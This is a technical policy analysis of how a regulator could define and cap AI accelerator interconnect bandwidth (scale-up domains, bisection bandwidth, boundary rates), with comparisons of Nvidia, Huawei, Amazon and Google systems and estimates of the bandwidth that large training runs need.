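By a scale-up domain, engineers mean roughly a group of chips that share memory, but scale-out networks also offer a form of shared memory. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network adapter move data straight into or out of another machine's memory without involving its CPU. Siman-Tov and Singh describe Google's scale-out network, Virgo, as an RDMA fabric, and the TPU 8t lets network adapters access the chip's high-bandwidth memory. Under the definition above, all 134,000 chips on Virgo would therefore share a scale-up domain.

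A regulator could tighten the definition by requiring that a chip reach remote memory with the same load and store instructions it uses for its own memory. UALink, an open alternative to NVLink, offers roughly this kind of memory access. But the links inside Google's TPU v4 pods use RDMA, so the stricter definition could leave a pod of thousands of chips with no scale-up domain. It also would not set a minimum speed, so it could include links that carry load and store instructions but are too slow to be of much use for training.

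A latency threshold has a different problem, because the ranges for scale-up and scale-out networks overlap. *Ethernet Standards for Scale-Up AI* (Ames, 2026) gives the requirement inside a rack as less than a microsecond. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* puts round trips at 1 to 20 microseconds for Ultra Ethernet, a standard aimed mainly at scale-out. But Converge Digest reports a chip-to-chip latency of just under 10 microseconds for Amazon's Trainium3, which falls within that range. A threshold low enough to exclude most scale-out networks would therefore break up Amazon's scale-up domain, and one high enough to keep the domain whole would admit many scale-out networks. Measured latency also depends on message size and network load, so the operator and the inspector could each obtain a number that suited them.

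### Ethernet moves inside the domain

Until recently, the protocol showed fairly clearly where scale-up ended and scale-out began. NVLink, Google's inter-chip interconnect, Amazon's NeuronLink and Huawei's UnifiedBus ran inside scale-up domains, and Ethernet or InfiniBand ran between them. Several groups have since begun adapting Ethernet to run inside the domain.

UALink started out separate from Ethernet switching. AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others launched it in 2024. In April 2025, the UALink Consortium (2025) released version 1.0, which supports 200 Gb/s per lane and up to 1,024 accelerators in a pod. Version 2.0 followed in April 2026. According to Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support and 200G Performance*, it lets the network perform some calculations and moves the physical and data-link layers, which govern how signals travel over a link, into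 a separate specification.

The market for dedicated UALink switches then shrank before it was established. Tom's Hardware's *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (2026) reports that the chip designer Marvell stopped developing them late in 2026 because its leading customers had chosen Ethernet. Marvell will support UALink over Ethernet, which keeps UALink's way of addressing memory but sends the traffic through Ethernet switches. AMD had already shown its MI455X platform with this combination. Astera Labs is the only prominent independent company still planning dedicated UALink switches.

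Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN) is a project of the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes open hardware designs. It began in October 2025 with 12 members, including AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and OpenAI. Converge Digest's *OCP Releases ESUN 1.0 Spec for Ethernet-Based Scale-Up AI Fabrics* counted more than 175 participating companies by the time of the first specification, early in 2026. The main technical change, according to Keysight's *ESUN Gives Up the IP Header* (2026), is that ESUN drops the IP header, the part of an ordinary data-centre packet that routers read to pass it between networks. A small, fixed group of chips does not need routing. ESUN also leaves the choice of memory protocol to the chip maker.

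Broadcom wrote its own specification, Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE). According to APNIC's *Scale-up fabrics* (2025), it hoped to make SUE a standard through the same Open Compute Project. Ultra Ethernet mostly serves scale-out. *UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale* (Meanor, 2025) announced it as a complete communication system for AI and scientific computing, covering adapters, switches, optics and cables. APNIC notes that some of its improvements to Ethernet can also help scale-up networks.

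A rule that treated all Ethernet as scale-out would now miss AMD's 72-GPU racks, while one that treated it all as scale-up would cover ordinary data centres. The missing IP header can't be used to classify the equipment, because it is a property of the traffic. ServerNews' *Upscale AI представил архитектуру Token Fabric для ИИ-фабрик* describes a switch chip from the start-up Upscale AI, planned for full release in early 2027. The chip supports ESUN, UALink over Ethernet, the transport part of SUE, and standard Ethernet with IP, so an inspector could not tell from the hardware which kind of network the switch served.

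The cables are converging as well. Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Broadcom, and Nvidia join hyperscalers to define optical scale-up interconnect* reports an agreement to develop one optical layer that could carry either UALink or NVLink. Even a list of protected brand names would need regular revision, since Amazon plans to add support for Nvidia's NVLink Fusion to its Trainium4 chip. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the chip's expected in-service date.

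### Links between data centres

Network makers now sell equipment for a third tier, called scale-across, which joins clusters in different buildings or cities so they can work on the same job. Broadcom treats it as separate from scale-up and scale-out, according to Converge Digest's *OCP Summit Keynote Broadcom's Ram Velaga Outlines ESUN*, and offers Ethernet switches for all three (Broadcom, 2026).

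Google extends very large training runs over several sites with its Jupiter network, which also gives chips access to storage. Gupta and Mugazambi claim that Google's software can now use more than a million TPUs in a single training cluster. Cisco (2026) reports that Microsoft has put 51.2-terabit-per-second systems based on Cisco's P200 routing chip into production.

That is 6.4 TB/s, about a tenth of the aggregate scale-up bandwidth inside one GB200 NVL72 rack. Shared among 100,000 chips, it would give each chip 64 MB/s. An H100 connects to its scale-out network at 50 GB/s. An operator can install many routers, but giving every chip that rate would take about 780 of them at each site.

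Latency is a poor test for telling scale-up from scale-out, but it distinguishes both from scale-across quite reliably, because distance sets a minimum delay that engineering cannot remove. Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a 20-kilometre link adds about 100 microseconds each way, ten times Amazon's latency figure for a whole scale-up domain.

### Setting a bandwidth level

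The remaining test is bandwidth per chip, and it fits today's machines best. According to SemiAnalysis, an H100 has 450 GB/s on NVLink and 50 GB/s on InfiniBand, a ninefold drop. Vera Rubin keeps the same ratio at four times the speed. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* puts its scale-out connection at 1.6 terabits per second, or 200 GB/s, for each GPU.

A rule could define the edge of the scale-up domain by the size of the drop in bandwidth or by a fixed bandwidth level. A rule based on the drop doesn't go out of date as all links get faster, but it needs one clear step, and Trainium2 has two. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Architecture* lists 1,024 GB/s per chip inside a 16-chip server and 256 GB/s between the four servers of an UltraServer. The scale-out network, which AWS calls EFA, provides 3,200 Gb/s per server, or 25 GB/s per chip. The rate falls by a factor of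 four at the first edge and about ten at the second, so a threefold threshold would put the edge at 16 chips and a fivefold threshold would put it at 64. Google's drop is also shrinking, from 96-fold for the TPU v5p to 48-fold for its successor in large pods, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. For the TPU 8t, Google doubled the scale-up rate and quadrupled the scale-out rate, which reduced the drop to 24-fold.

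With a fixed level, the regulator would name a rate and count every chip joined by a network that gives each chip at least that much. For Trainium2 the count would move as follows, if AWS's figures are one-way:

| Level (GB/s per chip) | Trainium2 chips counted | Slowest network included |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,024 | 1 | None |
| Above 256, up to 1,024 | 16 | Links inside a server |
| Above 25, up to 256 | 64 | Links between four servers |
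| 25 or less | up to about 100,000 | EFA |

The last figure comes from Converge Digest, which gives the maximum for Amazon's newer clusters as a million chips, ten times the previous generation. The chip count changes in jumps, so a small change in the bandwidth level either leaves the count the same or changes it greatly. AWS does not say whether its NeuronLink figures count one direction or both. If they count both, the one-way rate between servers is 128 GB/s, and a level of 200 GB/s would give a count of 16 chips instead of the 64 in the table. The rule would therefore have to specify whether bandwidth is counted in one direction or both.

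In late 2026, such a level can sit between 200 and 350 GB/s. The fastest scale-out connection, Vera Rubin's, runs at 200 GB/s, and the slowest links inside a domain that the rule is meant to cover, the CloudMatrix 384's, run at 350 to 400 GB/s. The table applies a level of 300 GB/s to the main systems and halves Google's published two-way rates.

| System | Rate inside the domain (GB/s per chip) | Rate outside (GB/s per chip) | Chips counted at 300 GB/s |
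|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 450 | 50 | 8 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | about 1,800 | 200 | 72 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 350–400 | – | 384 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | about 2,200 (direction not stated) | 25 | 144 |
| Google Ironwood | 600 | 12.5 | 9,216 |
| Google TPU 8t | about 1,200 | about 50 | 9,600 |

These counts match the domains the makers describe, but they make Google's torus look better connected than it is. A GPU in an NVL72 can send at its full rate to any other GPU in the rack. A TPU reaches its full rate only by using all six of its links at once, and most of its traffic to distant chips has to share links with other chips' traffic. If the largest v5p slice is cut in half across its longest side, 512 links of 100 GB/s cross the cut, which gives each of the 3,072 chips on one side about 17 GB/s to reach the other. Even a block of 64 chips can send out only 150 GB/s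 per chip when all of them send at once. Under a rule that required 200 GB/s per chip leaving a group, measured this way, Google's domain would end at 64 chips or fewer.

Both ways of counting are defensible, but their results differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Counting a chip's total rate is the better choice for a rule about training because, according to Gupta and Mugazambi, a torus is highly efficient for the neighbour-to-neighbour traffic typical of training dense models, those without separate experts. The regulator would still have to decide which links to add together. Amazon's two edges appear in the count only because AWS publishes separate rates for links inside a server and links between servers.

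A bandwidth level can serve as the main test, provided the rule specifies the direction, states how to add up a chip's links and counts every connection that the installed switches permit. The test doesn't depend on racks, hops or protocol names, but the level would need updating as networks get faster. Nvidia's scale-out rate rose from 50 to 200 GB/s between the H100 and Vera Rubin, and one more doubling would take it to 400 GB/s, as fast as the links inside a CloudMatrix 384. The regulator would then have to raise the level to avoid counting whole Nvidia clusters as single domains. But if the level were 500 GB/s, the CloudMatrix's links would fall below it, and each of its 384 chips would count as a separate domain.

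## What exactly a limit would count: links, domains or whole networks

A bandwidth level can mark the edge of a scale-up domain, but a limit must also specify which quantity it caps, and that choice determines which machines it forbids. A cap of 500 GB/s per chip would forbid Nvidia's NVL72 and allow Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, while a cap of 100 TB/s per domain would do the reverse.

### Five units and their formulas

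In these formulas n is the number of accelerators in a domain, and all rates are one-way.

1. Per-chip link bandwidth: b = k × r, for a chip with k scale-up links that each carry r. It largely determines how long a chip waits for data when it shares every layer with other chips, as in tensor parallelism. It leaves out how many chips share the network, so a domain of eight chips and a domain of 8,000 can have the same value.
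2. Domain size: n. It bounds how large a model, and how many experts, a developer can spread over the fastest links. It leaves out the speed of the chips and of the links.
3. Aggregate domain bandwidth: A = n × b. This is the total data that all the chips can send in a second. It leaves out how far the data has to travel, so a chip's bandwidth counts in full even if the chip spends most of it forwarding other chips' data.
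4. Bisection bandwidth: W = the smallest value of C(S) over every possible set S of n/2 chips, where C(S) is the rate at which S can send to the other half. It tracks exchange between any chip and any other, which expert parallelism requires. It leaves out traffic between neighbours, most of which never crosses the middle of the network.
5. Boundary rate: D = V / T, where V is the data that leaves a pod during a period T. It governs how quickly replicas in different pods can average their gradients. It leaves out everything inside the pod, including the number of chips.

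### The NVL72 and the CloudMatrix 384 in each unit

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives 900 GB/s per GPU in one direction, which fits the 1.8 TB/s on Nvidia's page, where both directions are counted. For the Ascend 910C, the comparison below uses 350 GB/s, the lower of the two earlier figures. Tom's Hardware also gives this figure, citing SemiAnalysis. With the 400 GB/s that Huawei's own figure implies, Nvidia's lead per chip would shrink from a factor of 2.6 to about 2.3, and Huawei's lead in aggregate bandwidth would grow from a factor of 2.1 to 2.4.

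Bisection bandwidth is easy to calculate for a non-blocking network. Every chip in one half can send to the other half at its full rate, so W = n × b / 2, which is half the aggregate. Both machines appear to be non-blocking. Zuo and colleagues describe the CloudMatrix's network that way, and the hardware vendor AMAX (2024) lists exactly as many switch ports in the NVL72 as its GPUs have links.

| Unit | NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Which is larger |
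|---|---|---|---|
| Per-chip link bandwidth | 0.9 TB/s | 0.35 TB/s | Nvidia, 2.6 to 1 |
| Domain size | 72 | 384 | Huawei, 5.3 to 1 |
| Aggregate domain bandwidth | 64.8 TB/s | 134.4 TB/s | Huawei, 2.1 to 1 |
| Bisection bandwidth | 32.4 TB/s | 67.2 TB/s | Huawei, 2.1 to 1 |
| Boundary rate, as installed | 3.6 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | Huawei, 5.3 to 1 |
| For comparison: link bandwidth per PFLOPS (BF16) | 0.36 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | Huawei, 1.2 to 1 |

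The last row explains much of the disagreement among the other rows. Both companies provide link bandwidth roughly in proportion to arithmetic speed, but Huawei spreads the arithmetic over more chips, so units that count chips exaggerate the difference between the two machines.

The boundary row treats each domain as one pod and shows the maximum rate at which data could leave it over its scale-out network. Each accelerator in either machine has one 400 Gb/s scale-out connection, so the ratio between the machines in this row equals the ratio of their chip counts. A boundary cap strict enough to impede training would hold both machines far below these rates.

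### Equal aggregate bandwidth, unequal bisection bandwidth

Suppose engineers rewired the CloudMatrix's 384 chips as a 6 × 8 × 8 torus, the grid of closed rings that Google uses, and kept 350 GB/s per chip. Each chip would split its bandwidth evenly among links to six neighbours, with 58.3 GB/s on each. The domain size and the aggregate bandwidth would stay the same.

The torus's bisection bandwidth is the bandwidth between its two halves when it is cut across one of the sides that are eight chips long. Each of the 6 × 8 = 48 rows of chips running in that direction closes into a ring, so the cut severs it in two places, and 96 links connect the halves. Together they carry 5.6 TB/s each way. That is a twelfth of the bisection bandwidth of the non-blocking CloudMatrix and about a sixth of the NVL72's, even though the NVL72 has less than half the torus's aggregate bandwidth.

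In general, if a torus has sides p, q and L, where L is the longest side and an even number, 2pq links cross the cut. Each carries b/6, for a total of pqb/3. A non-blocking network with the same chips would carry pqLb/2, so the torus carries 2/(3L) as much. That fraction is 1/12 when the longest side is eight chips and 1/36 when it is 24, as in Google's largest TPU v5p arrangement. It falls as L grows because lengthening the torus adds chips on both sides of the cut but no links across it.

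How much a twelfth of the bisection bandwidth would slow training depends on which chips exchange data. If chips exchange data only with their neighbours, each can still use all 350 GB/s. If every chip sends equal amounts to every other, only about half of the data crosses the cut, so the crossing links limit each chip to about 58 GB/s, a sixth of the non-blocking rate.

*Measuring and Understanding Throughput of Network Topologies* (Abdu Jyothi, Singla and colleagues, 2014) gives a second way to estimate this rate. Data that travels over several links uses capacity on each of them, so the rate per flow cannot exceed the total link capacity divided by the product of the number of flows and the average path length. In the 384-chip torus, the average path is about 5.5 links long, which limits each chip to roughly 64 GB/s, close to the first estimate. In all-to-all exchange, torus chips use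 most of their bandwidth to forward other chips' data.

### Why bisection bandwidth is awkward as a legal unit

Operators can also change a torus's bisection bandwidth without new hardware. *TPU v4* (2023) describes a "twisted" torus, in which Google connects some of the links between its 64-chip cubes differently. In a test of all-to-all traffic, the twist made 128 chips 1.63 times as fast and 256 chips 1.31 times as fast. It would not change per-chip bandwidth, domain size or aggregate bandwidth. Operators can reset Google's optical switches in software and, according to *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026), configure the routes for each job. A rule would therefore have to specify the highest bisection bandwidth that a machine's switches allow.

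The figure is also hard to calculate. Abdu Jyothi and colleagues point out that finding the worst cut is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every network. Formulas exist for regular designs such as a torus, so the difficulty is mainly with irregular networks, but a limit might give manufacturers a reason to build those.

A manufacturer could meet a cap on bisection bandwidth by removing links between the two halves of a network, and might lose little all-to-all performance. *High Throughput Data Center Topology Design* (2013) examines networks made of two equal groups of switches. Bisection bandwidth starts to fall once less than half of the network's capacity runs between the groups, but throughput holds up until that share is much smaller, on the order of one divided by the average path length.

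A regulator could cap all-to-all throughput directly, since it is efficient to compute for a given network. Abdu Jyothi and colleagues also prove that any traffic pattern that stays within each machine's sending and receiving limits reaches at least half the all-to-all rate. But that is a lower bound, and a cap needs an upper bound on how fast other traffic patterns can run. A torus, for example, can have low all-to-all throughput and still allow fast exchange between neighbours.

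### One direction or two

From 2022 to 2023, the United States applied a limit of 600 GB/s per chip. A 910C would be within that limit if the rule counted one direction (350 GB/s) but over it if the rule counted both (700 GB/s). The US rule specified an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs", according to the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), so it counted both directions. A treaty that gave only the number could be read either way.

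Manufacturers' specifications would not resolve the dispute. Nvidia's advertised 130 TB/s for the NVL72 adds both directions, whereas Zuo and colleagues label all of Huawei's bandwidth figures as one-way. An official who compared Nvidia's 130 TB/s with the CloudMatrix's one-way 134 TB/s would conclude that the machines were about equal, although Huawei's has about twice the bandwidth.

Published totals also differ in which parts they count. Tom's Hardware reports 687.5 TB/s for the CloudMatrix, which comes from adding the rates of all 6,912 optical modules at 800 Gb/s each. This total counts the modules at both ends of each link and includes some that serve the scale-out network. At the 400 Gb/s per module that Patel and colleagues report, the total would be about 346 TB/s, still more than twice the chips' combined bandwidth.

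AMAX's page gives both 130 TB/s and 1 petabyte per second for the NVL72. The larger number is probably the total for 576 GPUs at 1.8 TB/s each. *NVLink & NVLink Switch*, from the reseller Advanced HPC, lists 576 GPUs as the maximum NVLink domain.

Such problems can affect both numbers in a ratio of bandwidth to compute. Nvidia lists 360 PFLOPS in BF16 for the NVL72, twice the 180 in SemiAnalysis' comparison, apparently because Nvidia assumes a shortcut that skips zeros in the calculation. Dividing 130 TB/s by 360 PFLOPS still gives the right answer, 0.36, but only because both numbers are doubled. Doubling only the compute would give 0.18, and doubling only the bandwidth would give 0.72.

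Inside a domain, a limit can count bandwidth in one direction or the sum of both, as long as the rule specifies which, because current scale-up links carry the same rate each way. At a pod's boundary, a cap on the sum would let the operator use nearly the whole allowance in one direction. Separate caps on sending and receiving would prevent that and would suit gradient averaging, which needs traffic in both directions.

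US export controls on chips offer a precedent for writing the calculation into the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, received complaints that companies could calculate its 2022 measure of chip performance in several ways. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that measure with "total processing performance" and set out how to compute it.

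### Products that would satisfy the letter of a limit

If a rule capped the speed of each link, a manufacturer could still raise total bandwidth by adding links. Nvidia has done this for commercial reasons. Advanced HPC's table shows NVLink bandwidth per GPU, counted two-way, rising from 300 to 900 GB/s as the number of links rose from six to 18, while each link stayed at 50 GB/s. The American rule's phrase "over all inputs and outputs" would cover this design. The rule also applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed rate, so a manufacturer could not comply by switching off some ports in software.

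The US wording exempted connections to volatile memory, which every accelerator needs. In a machine like the CloudMatrix, accelerators reach a shared pool of CPU memory over the same network that joins them to each other, and two chips can exchange data by writing to the pool and reading from it. A manufacturer might argue that these links are memory connections and therefore exempt. Limiting the exemption to memory inside the accelerator's own package would rule out that argument.

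Package size affects both per-chip bandwidth and domain size. Larger packages put more compute in each "chip", so a manufacturer can make a domain more powerful while staying under a cap on its size. Traffic between dies in the same package is also not counted. Counting dies instead would make the CloudMatrix a domain of 768 units with 175 GB/s each, but a manufacturer could then enlarge the die. A cap on the total compute in a domain would be harder to get around by repackaging. Huawei's lead, which is 5.3 to 1 in chips, would be only 1.7 to 1 by that measure.

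Buyers could get around a per-chip bandwidth cap in the opposite way, by using many small chips, since each one gets the full allowance. The Bureau of Industry and Security faced a similar problem when limiting computing performance. It added a limit on "performance density", roughly performance relative to chip area, so that buyers could not get around the rules by combining more, smaller chips. The equivalent for links would be a cap on bandwidth per PFLOPS. That cap alone would allow faster processors more bandwidth, so it would have to be combined with an absolute limit.

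A domain with 72 chips on the day of an inspection might have idle switch ports for hundreds more. Counting every chip that the installed switches can connect would include those ports without changing the count for the NVL72 or the CloudMatrix.

A cap on aggregate bandwidth gives manufacturers a reason to divide a domain in two and connect the halves at just below the rate that defines a domain, so that each half counts separately with half the total bandwidth. To counter this, a rule could add together the bandwidth of all domains connected above a second, lower rate. It should also state whether CPU links count, since the CloudMatrix's scale-up network connects 192 CPUs as well as its accelerators.

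The main design question for a boundary cap is how many networks leave the pod. The CloudMatrix has two besides its scale-up network, one connecting it to accelerators in other supernodes and one to storage, management and outside services. A cap on only the first, the scale-out network, would miss the second. The rule would also need to measure traffic over a short period, because a daily average permits large bursts. It would need to fix the amount of compute per pod too, because a larger pod could do more work behind the same boundary. No definition of the data rate can prevent developers from compressing what they send, so the only remedy for compression is a lower cap.

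Each unit therefore needs different supporting clauses, and a rule that combined several units would need more measurements to enforce.

| Unit | What it tracks in training | What it misses | Design that could satisfy the letter | Wording that would narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-chip link bandwidth | Waiting time when chips share layers | Number of chips | More links, ports disabled in software, smaller chips | Sum all links that software can enable, and add a cap per PFLOPS |
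| Domain size | Room for a model and its experts | Speed of chips and links | Larger packages, idle switch ports | Cap compute per domain, and count every chip the switches can connect |
| Aggregate domain bandwidth | Total exchange inside the domain | Distance the data travels | Two smaller domains joined just below the cut-off | Add together domains linked above a second, lower rate |
| Bisection bandwidth | Exchange between any two chips | Traffic between neighbours | Fewer links between halves, wiring changed by software | Use the highest value any switch setting allows, and test all-to-all throughput |
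| Boundary rate | Gradient averaging between pods | Everything inside the pod | Extra networks, short bursts, larger pods | Cover every exit in each direction over a short period, and fix compute per pod |

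## How much bandwidth large training runs need

The case for a limit assumes that large training runs need fast links among many chips. This is largely true within a replica, but the links between replicas can be much slower. A full Nvidia rack training a dense model may need to send out only about a thousandth as much data as its GPUs can send each other.

### Averaging gradients between replicas

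The bandwidth that data parallelism needs is the data a replica sends per step, divided by the time the step takes.

Training a dense model takes about six operations per parameter for every token. A replica with N parameters that performs F operations per second and processes B tokens per step therefore computes for 6NB/F seconds. It also has to average its gradients with those of the other replicas. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that each participant must receive about two numbers for every number averaged, because the replicas first add up partial sums and then distribute the finished averages. Each participant sends as much as it receives. At b bytes per number, that comes to 2bN bytes, so:

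required rate = 2bN ÷ (6NB/F) = bF/(3B) bytes per second

The bandwidth needed to send gradients does not depend on the model's size, because doubling the number of parameters doubles both the gradients to send and the time it takes to compute them.

SemiAnalysis lists each GPU in an NVL72 at 2.5 PFLOPS in BF16, which gives 180 PFLOPS for the rack. At 40% utilisation, F is 72 PFLOPS. With two bytes per number and a million tokens per step, the rack has to send 48 GB/s. Its GPUs can send each other 64.8 TB/s (about 1,350 times as much), and its scale-out connections can carry 3.6 TB/s (75 times as much).

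*Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) uses a test model with 480 billion parameters and 100 layers. One rack training this model would process about 25,000 tokens per second, so a step of a million tokens would take 40 seconds and produce 1.9 terabytes of traffic. The installed scale-out connections could carry that in about half a second. The traffic averages 48 GB/s over the whole step, but the gradients are only final near the end. On a link of exactly 48 GB/s, a developer who could not overlap the transfer with computation would need 80 seconds per step instead of 40.

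Assuming 40% utilisation, the same method gives about 260 GB/s for each of Llama 3.1's replicas of 128 H100s. Each replica needed more bandwidth than the NVL72 does, despite being slower, because it processed only about 130,000 tokens per step. Scher and Thiergart calculated half as much, 131 GB/s, because they counted each gradient once. Their figure is achievable with switches that add up gradients in transit, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say can roughly halve the traffic.

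Batch size matters even more when a run grows. If a developer adds replicas without enlarging the total batch, each replica gets fewer tokens per step and has to exchange gradients more often. Each replica's share of the run's speed equals its share of the batch, so the ratio of speed to batch size, F/B, is the same for one replica as for the whole run. Each replica must therefore send data at a rate of bF/(3B), where F and B are the speed and batch size of the whole run, no matter how many chips the replica contains.

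With 100,000 of these GPUs and a batch of 60 million tokens, the batch size Hugging Face reports for DeepSeek, each replica would have to send 1.1 TB/s. That is 15 GB/s per GPU if a replica fills one rack, less than a third of what the scale-out connections provide, and 1.5 GB/s per GPU if it fills ten racks.

### How far the batch can grow

A larger batch reduces the required bandwidth, so a developer with a slow link would want to increase the batch size. The benefit ends around the critical batch size. The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction to change the weights, and more tokens make the estimate more precise. As *Power Lines* (2025) explains, doubling a small batch halves the number of steps needed to reach a given result, without increasing total tokens. Once the estimate is precise, extra tokens in the batch improve it only slightly.

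Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite an approximate formula from 2018 for the improvement that one step brings:

improvement = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch ÷ batch)

At the critical batch size, a step achieves half the maximum improvement. At ten times that size, it achieves 91%, which is only 1.8 times as much. By this formula, a developer who used the larger batch to cut bandwidth tenfold would need about 5.5 times as much computation to train the same model.

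Researchers disagree about the critical batch size for frontier models. *Power Lines* reports a 2024 result of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the total number of training tokens, fitted on a model with 302 million parameters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the same formula and keeps its batches at least 20% below the result. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the coefficient as 17.75. For the 15.6 trillion tokens in the Llama estimate, the critical batch size is 36 million tokens with the first coefficient and 28 million with the second.

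The ceiling may be higher in practice. DeepSeek's 60 million tokens per batch is about twice what the formula gives for a run of that length. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches of up to 2 million tokens in runs of 10.4 billion tokens, for which the formula gives about 1 million. The best loss (the measure of prediction error) changed by no more than 0.004. That experiment used a different training method and its runs were over a thousand times shorter than a frontier run, so it is weak evidence about runs on trillions of tokens.

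Even so, if the formula is roughly right, larger runs need more bandwidth. Under the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a run with ten times the computation uses 3.2 times the tokens and has a critical batch 1.7 times as large. To finish in the same time, the cluster must be ten times as fast, so each replica needs nearly six times the bandwidth. A fixed cap on bandwidth between replicas would therefore constrain larger runs more, as its advocates intend.

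### Traffic inside a replica

Tensor and pipeline parallelism send activations for every token, so a larger batch does not reduce their traffic per token. The table applies Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas to the 480-billion-parameter model, with one NVL72 divided into nine pipeline stages of eight GPUs. L is the number of layers (100), and d is the number of values that represent a token between layers (20,480).

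| Method | Numbers sent per token | Rate for the whole rack | Average per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, B = 1 million | 2N/B | 48 GB/s | 0.7 GB/s |
| Pipeline parallelism, P = 9 stages | 2d(P − 1) | 16 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s |
| Tensor parallelism, T = 8 GPUs per stage | 4Ld(T − 1) | 2,900 GB/s | 40 GB/s |

Tensor parallelism produces 60 times as much traffic as gradient averaging, and the GPUs usually have to wait for it. The transfers would add about 4% to the computing time over NVLink at 900 GB/s, and 80% over a 50 GB/s scale-out connection. The formula assumes that the GPUs combine their results once per layer in each direction. Many models do so twice, which doubles both percentages.

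Traffic also rises with the number of GPUs that share a layer. If all 72 GPUs shared every layer of this model, each would have to send about 400 GB/s. Splitting the weight matrices along both dimensions instead of one would reduce that to about 190 GB/s, still almost four times the capacity of a 50 GB/s connection.

Pipeline parallelism needs the least bandwidth, but it can leave chips idle for much of the time. If a batch passes through P stages in m pieces, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time. With 16 stages, each chip is idle 19% of the time with 64 pieces and 48% with 16 pieces. Adding model replicas without enlarging the batch leaves fewer pieces for each replica, so pipelines become less efficient as a run spreads over more chips. Newer schedules can eliminate the idle time if there are about twice as many pieces as stages.

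### Why mixture-of-experts models need more of both

Expert parallelism sends each token's activations to its k chosen experts and back, in both the forward and backward passes, for a total of 4kd numbers per layer. Each expert typically has three weight matrices of d × m numbers, where m is the expert's inner width, so the chosen experts perform 18kdm operations per token. At two bytes per number, expert parallelism therefore sends 4/(9m) bytes per operation. This doesn't depend on the number of experts per token, but narrow experts need more bandwidth than wide ones for the same amount of computation.

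*LatentMoE* (2026) gives the dimensions of one such model, Qwen3-235B, as an example of deployment on 64 GPUs linked by NVLink. The model's experts have an inner width of 1,536. A GPU training them at an effective speed of 1 PFLOPS (40% of 2.5 PFLOPS) would have to send about 290 GB/s. NVLink could carry three times that much, but a 50 GB/s connection could carry only just over a sixth of it. The average over a whole training step would be lower, because the GPUs also work on parts of the model that have no experts.

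Traffic between replicas also rises, because nearly every expert receives some tokens over a full batch and the replicas have to average the gradients of all the experts. The data-parallel requirement therefore grows by the ratio of total parameters to those used per token. Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, so the rack's requirement rises from 48 GB/s to about 510 GB/s, which is still only a seventh of its scale-out capacity.

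### Delay, and the 2024 model of data-movement limits

More bandwidth does not shorten the minimum delay before a message arrives. Because layers and training steps must run in order, this delay limits how short a training run can be. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count two matrix multiplications per layer in each of the forward and backward passes. If each multiplication takes at least t seconds, including communication, a training step for a model with L layers takes at least 4Lt seconds.

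Latency hardly matters at present. By one estimate, a single message over InfiniBand takes about one microsecond and combining results among eight GPUs takes about ten microseconds, while a typical matrix multiplication in training takes one to ten milliseconds. But larger models need more training tokens, and if the batch size does not grow in proportion, the run needs more steps and has less time for each.

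Their 2024 paper combined these constraints into a theoretical model of the largest training run a developer could finish in three months with H100-era hardware. In the baseline case, data movement began to reduce hardware utilisation at about 10²⁸ operations, and latency made runs above about 10³¹ operations impossible. Epoch AI's account of the same work gives the limits as 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹. The largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI expected training runs to reach the lower limit in around three years.

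The lower limit depended heavily on the assumed batch of 4 million tokens. In the paper's simplified formula, the threshold rises with the square of the batch size, so a 60-million-token batch would raise it more than 200-fold if nothing else changed. Epoch AI itself calculated that the faster batch growth found in 2024 would move the point where utilisation falls to about 3 × 10³⁰ operations. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still repeats the original limits, but 2 × 10²⁸ is not a known ceiling. The model also assumes ideal conditions, including an even load across experts and only one expert per token. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) turned the model into a public tool in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*.

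The more lasting result for policy is the difference between bandwidth limits and delay limits. Adding chips does not speed up a run limited by delay, but it can still speed up one limited by bandwidth, though inefficiently. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation under a bandwidth limit falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so ten times as many GPUs would still make the run about five times as fast. A bandwidth cap therefore makes large runs more expensive but sets no firm ceiling unless the developer is also short of chips.

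### How training speed changes with domain size

Measuring the effect of a larger domain requires training the same model on the same chips and changing only the domain, but most published comparisons change several things at once. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports about three times as many tokens per second on each GB200 GPU as on each H100. The GB200 systems can have domains of 72 GPUs instead of eight, but each GPU is also 2.5 times as fast, according to SemiAnalysis's figures. The domain, faster memory and all other changes together therefore account for a factor of only about 1.2. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, which used domains of eight GPUs, notes that its results are not directly comparable with those from an NVL72 for similar reasons.

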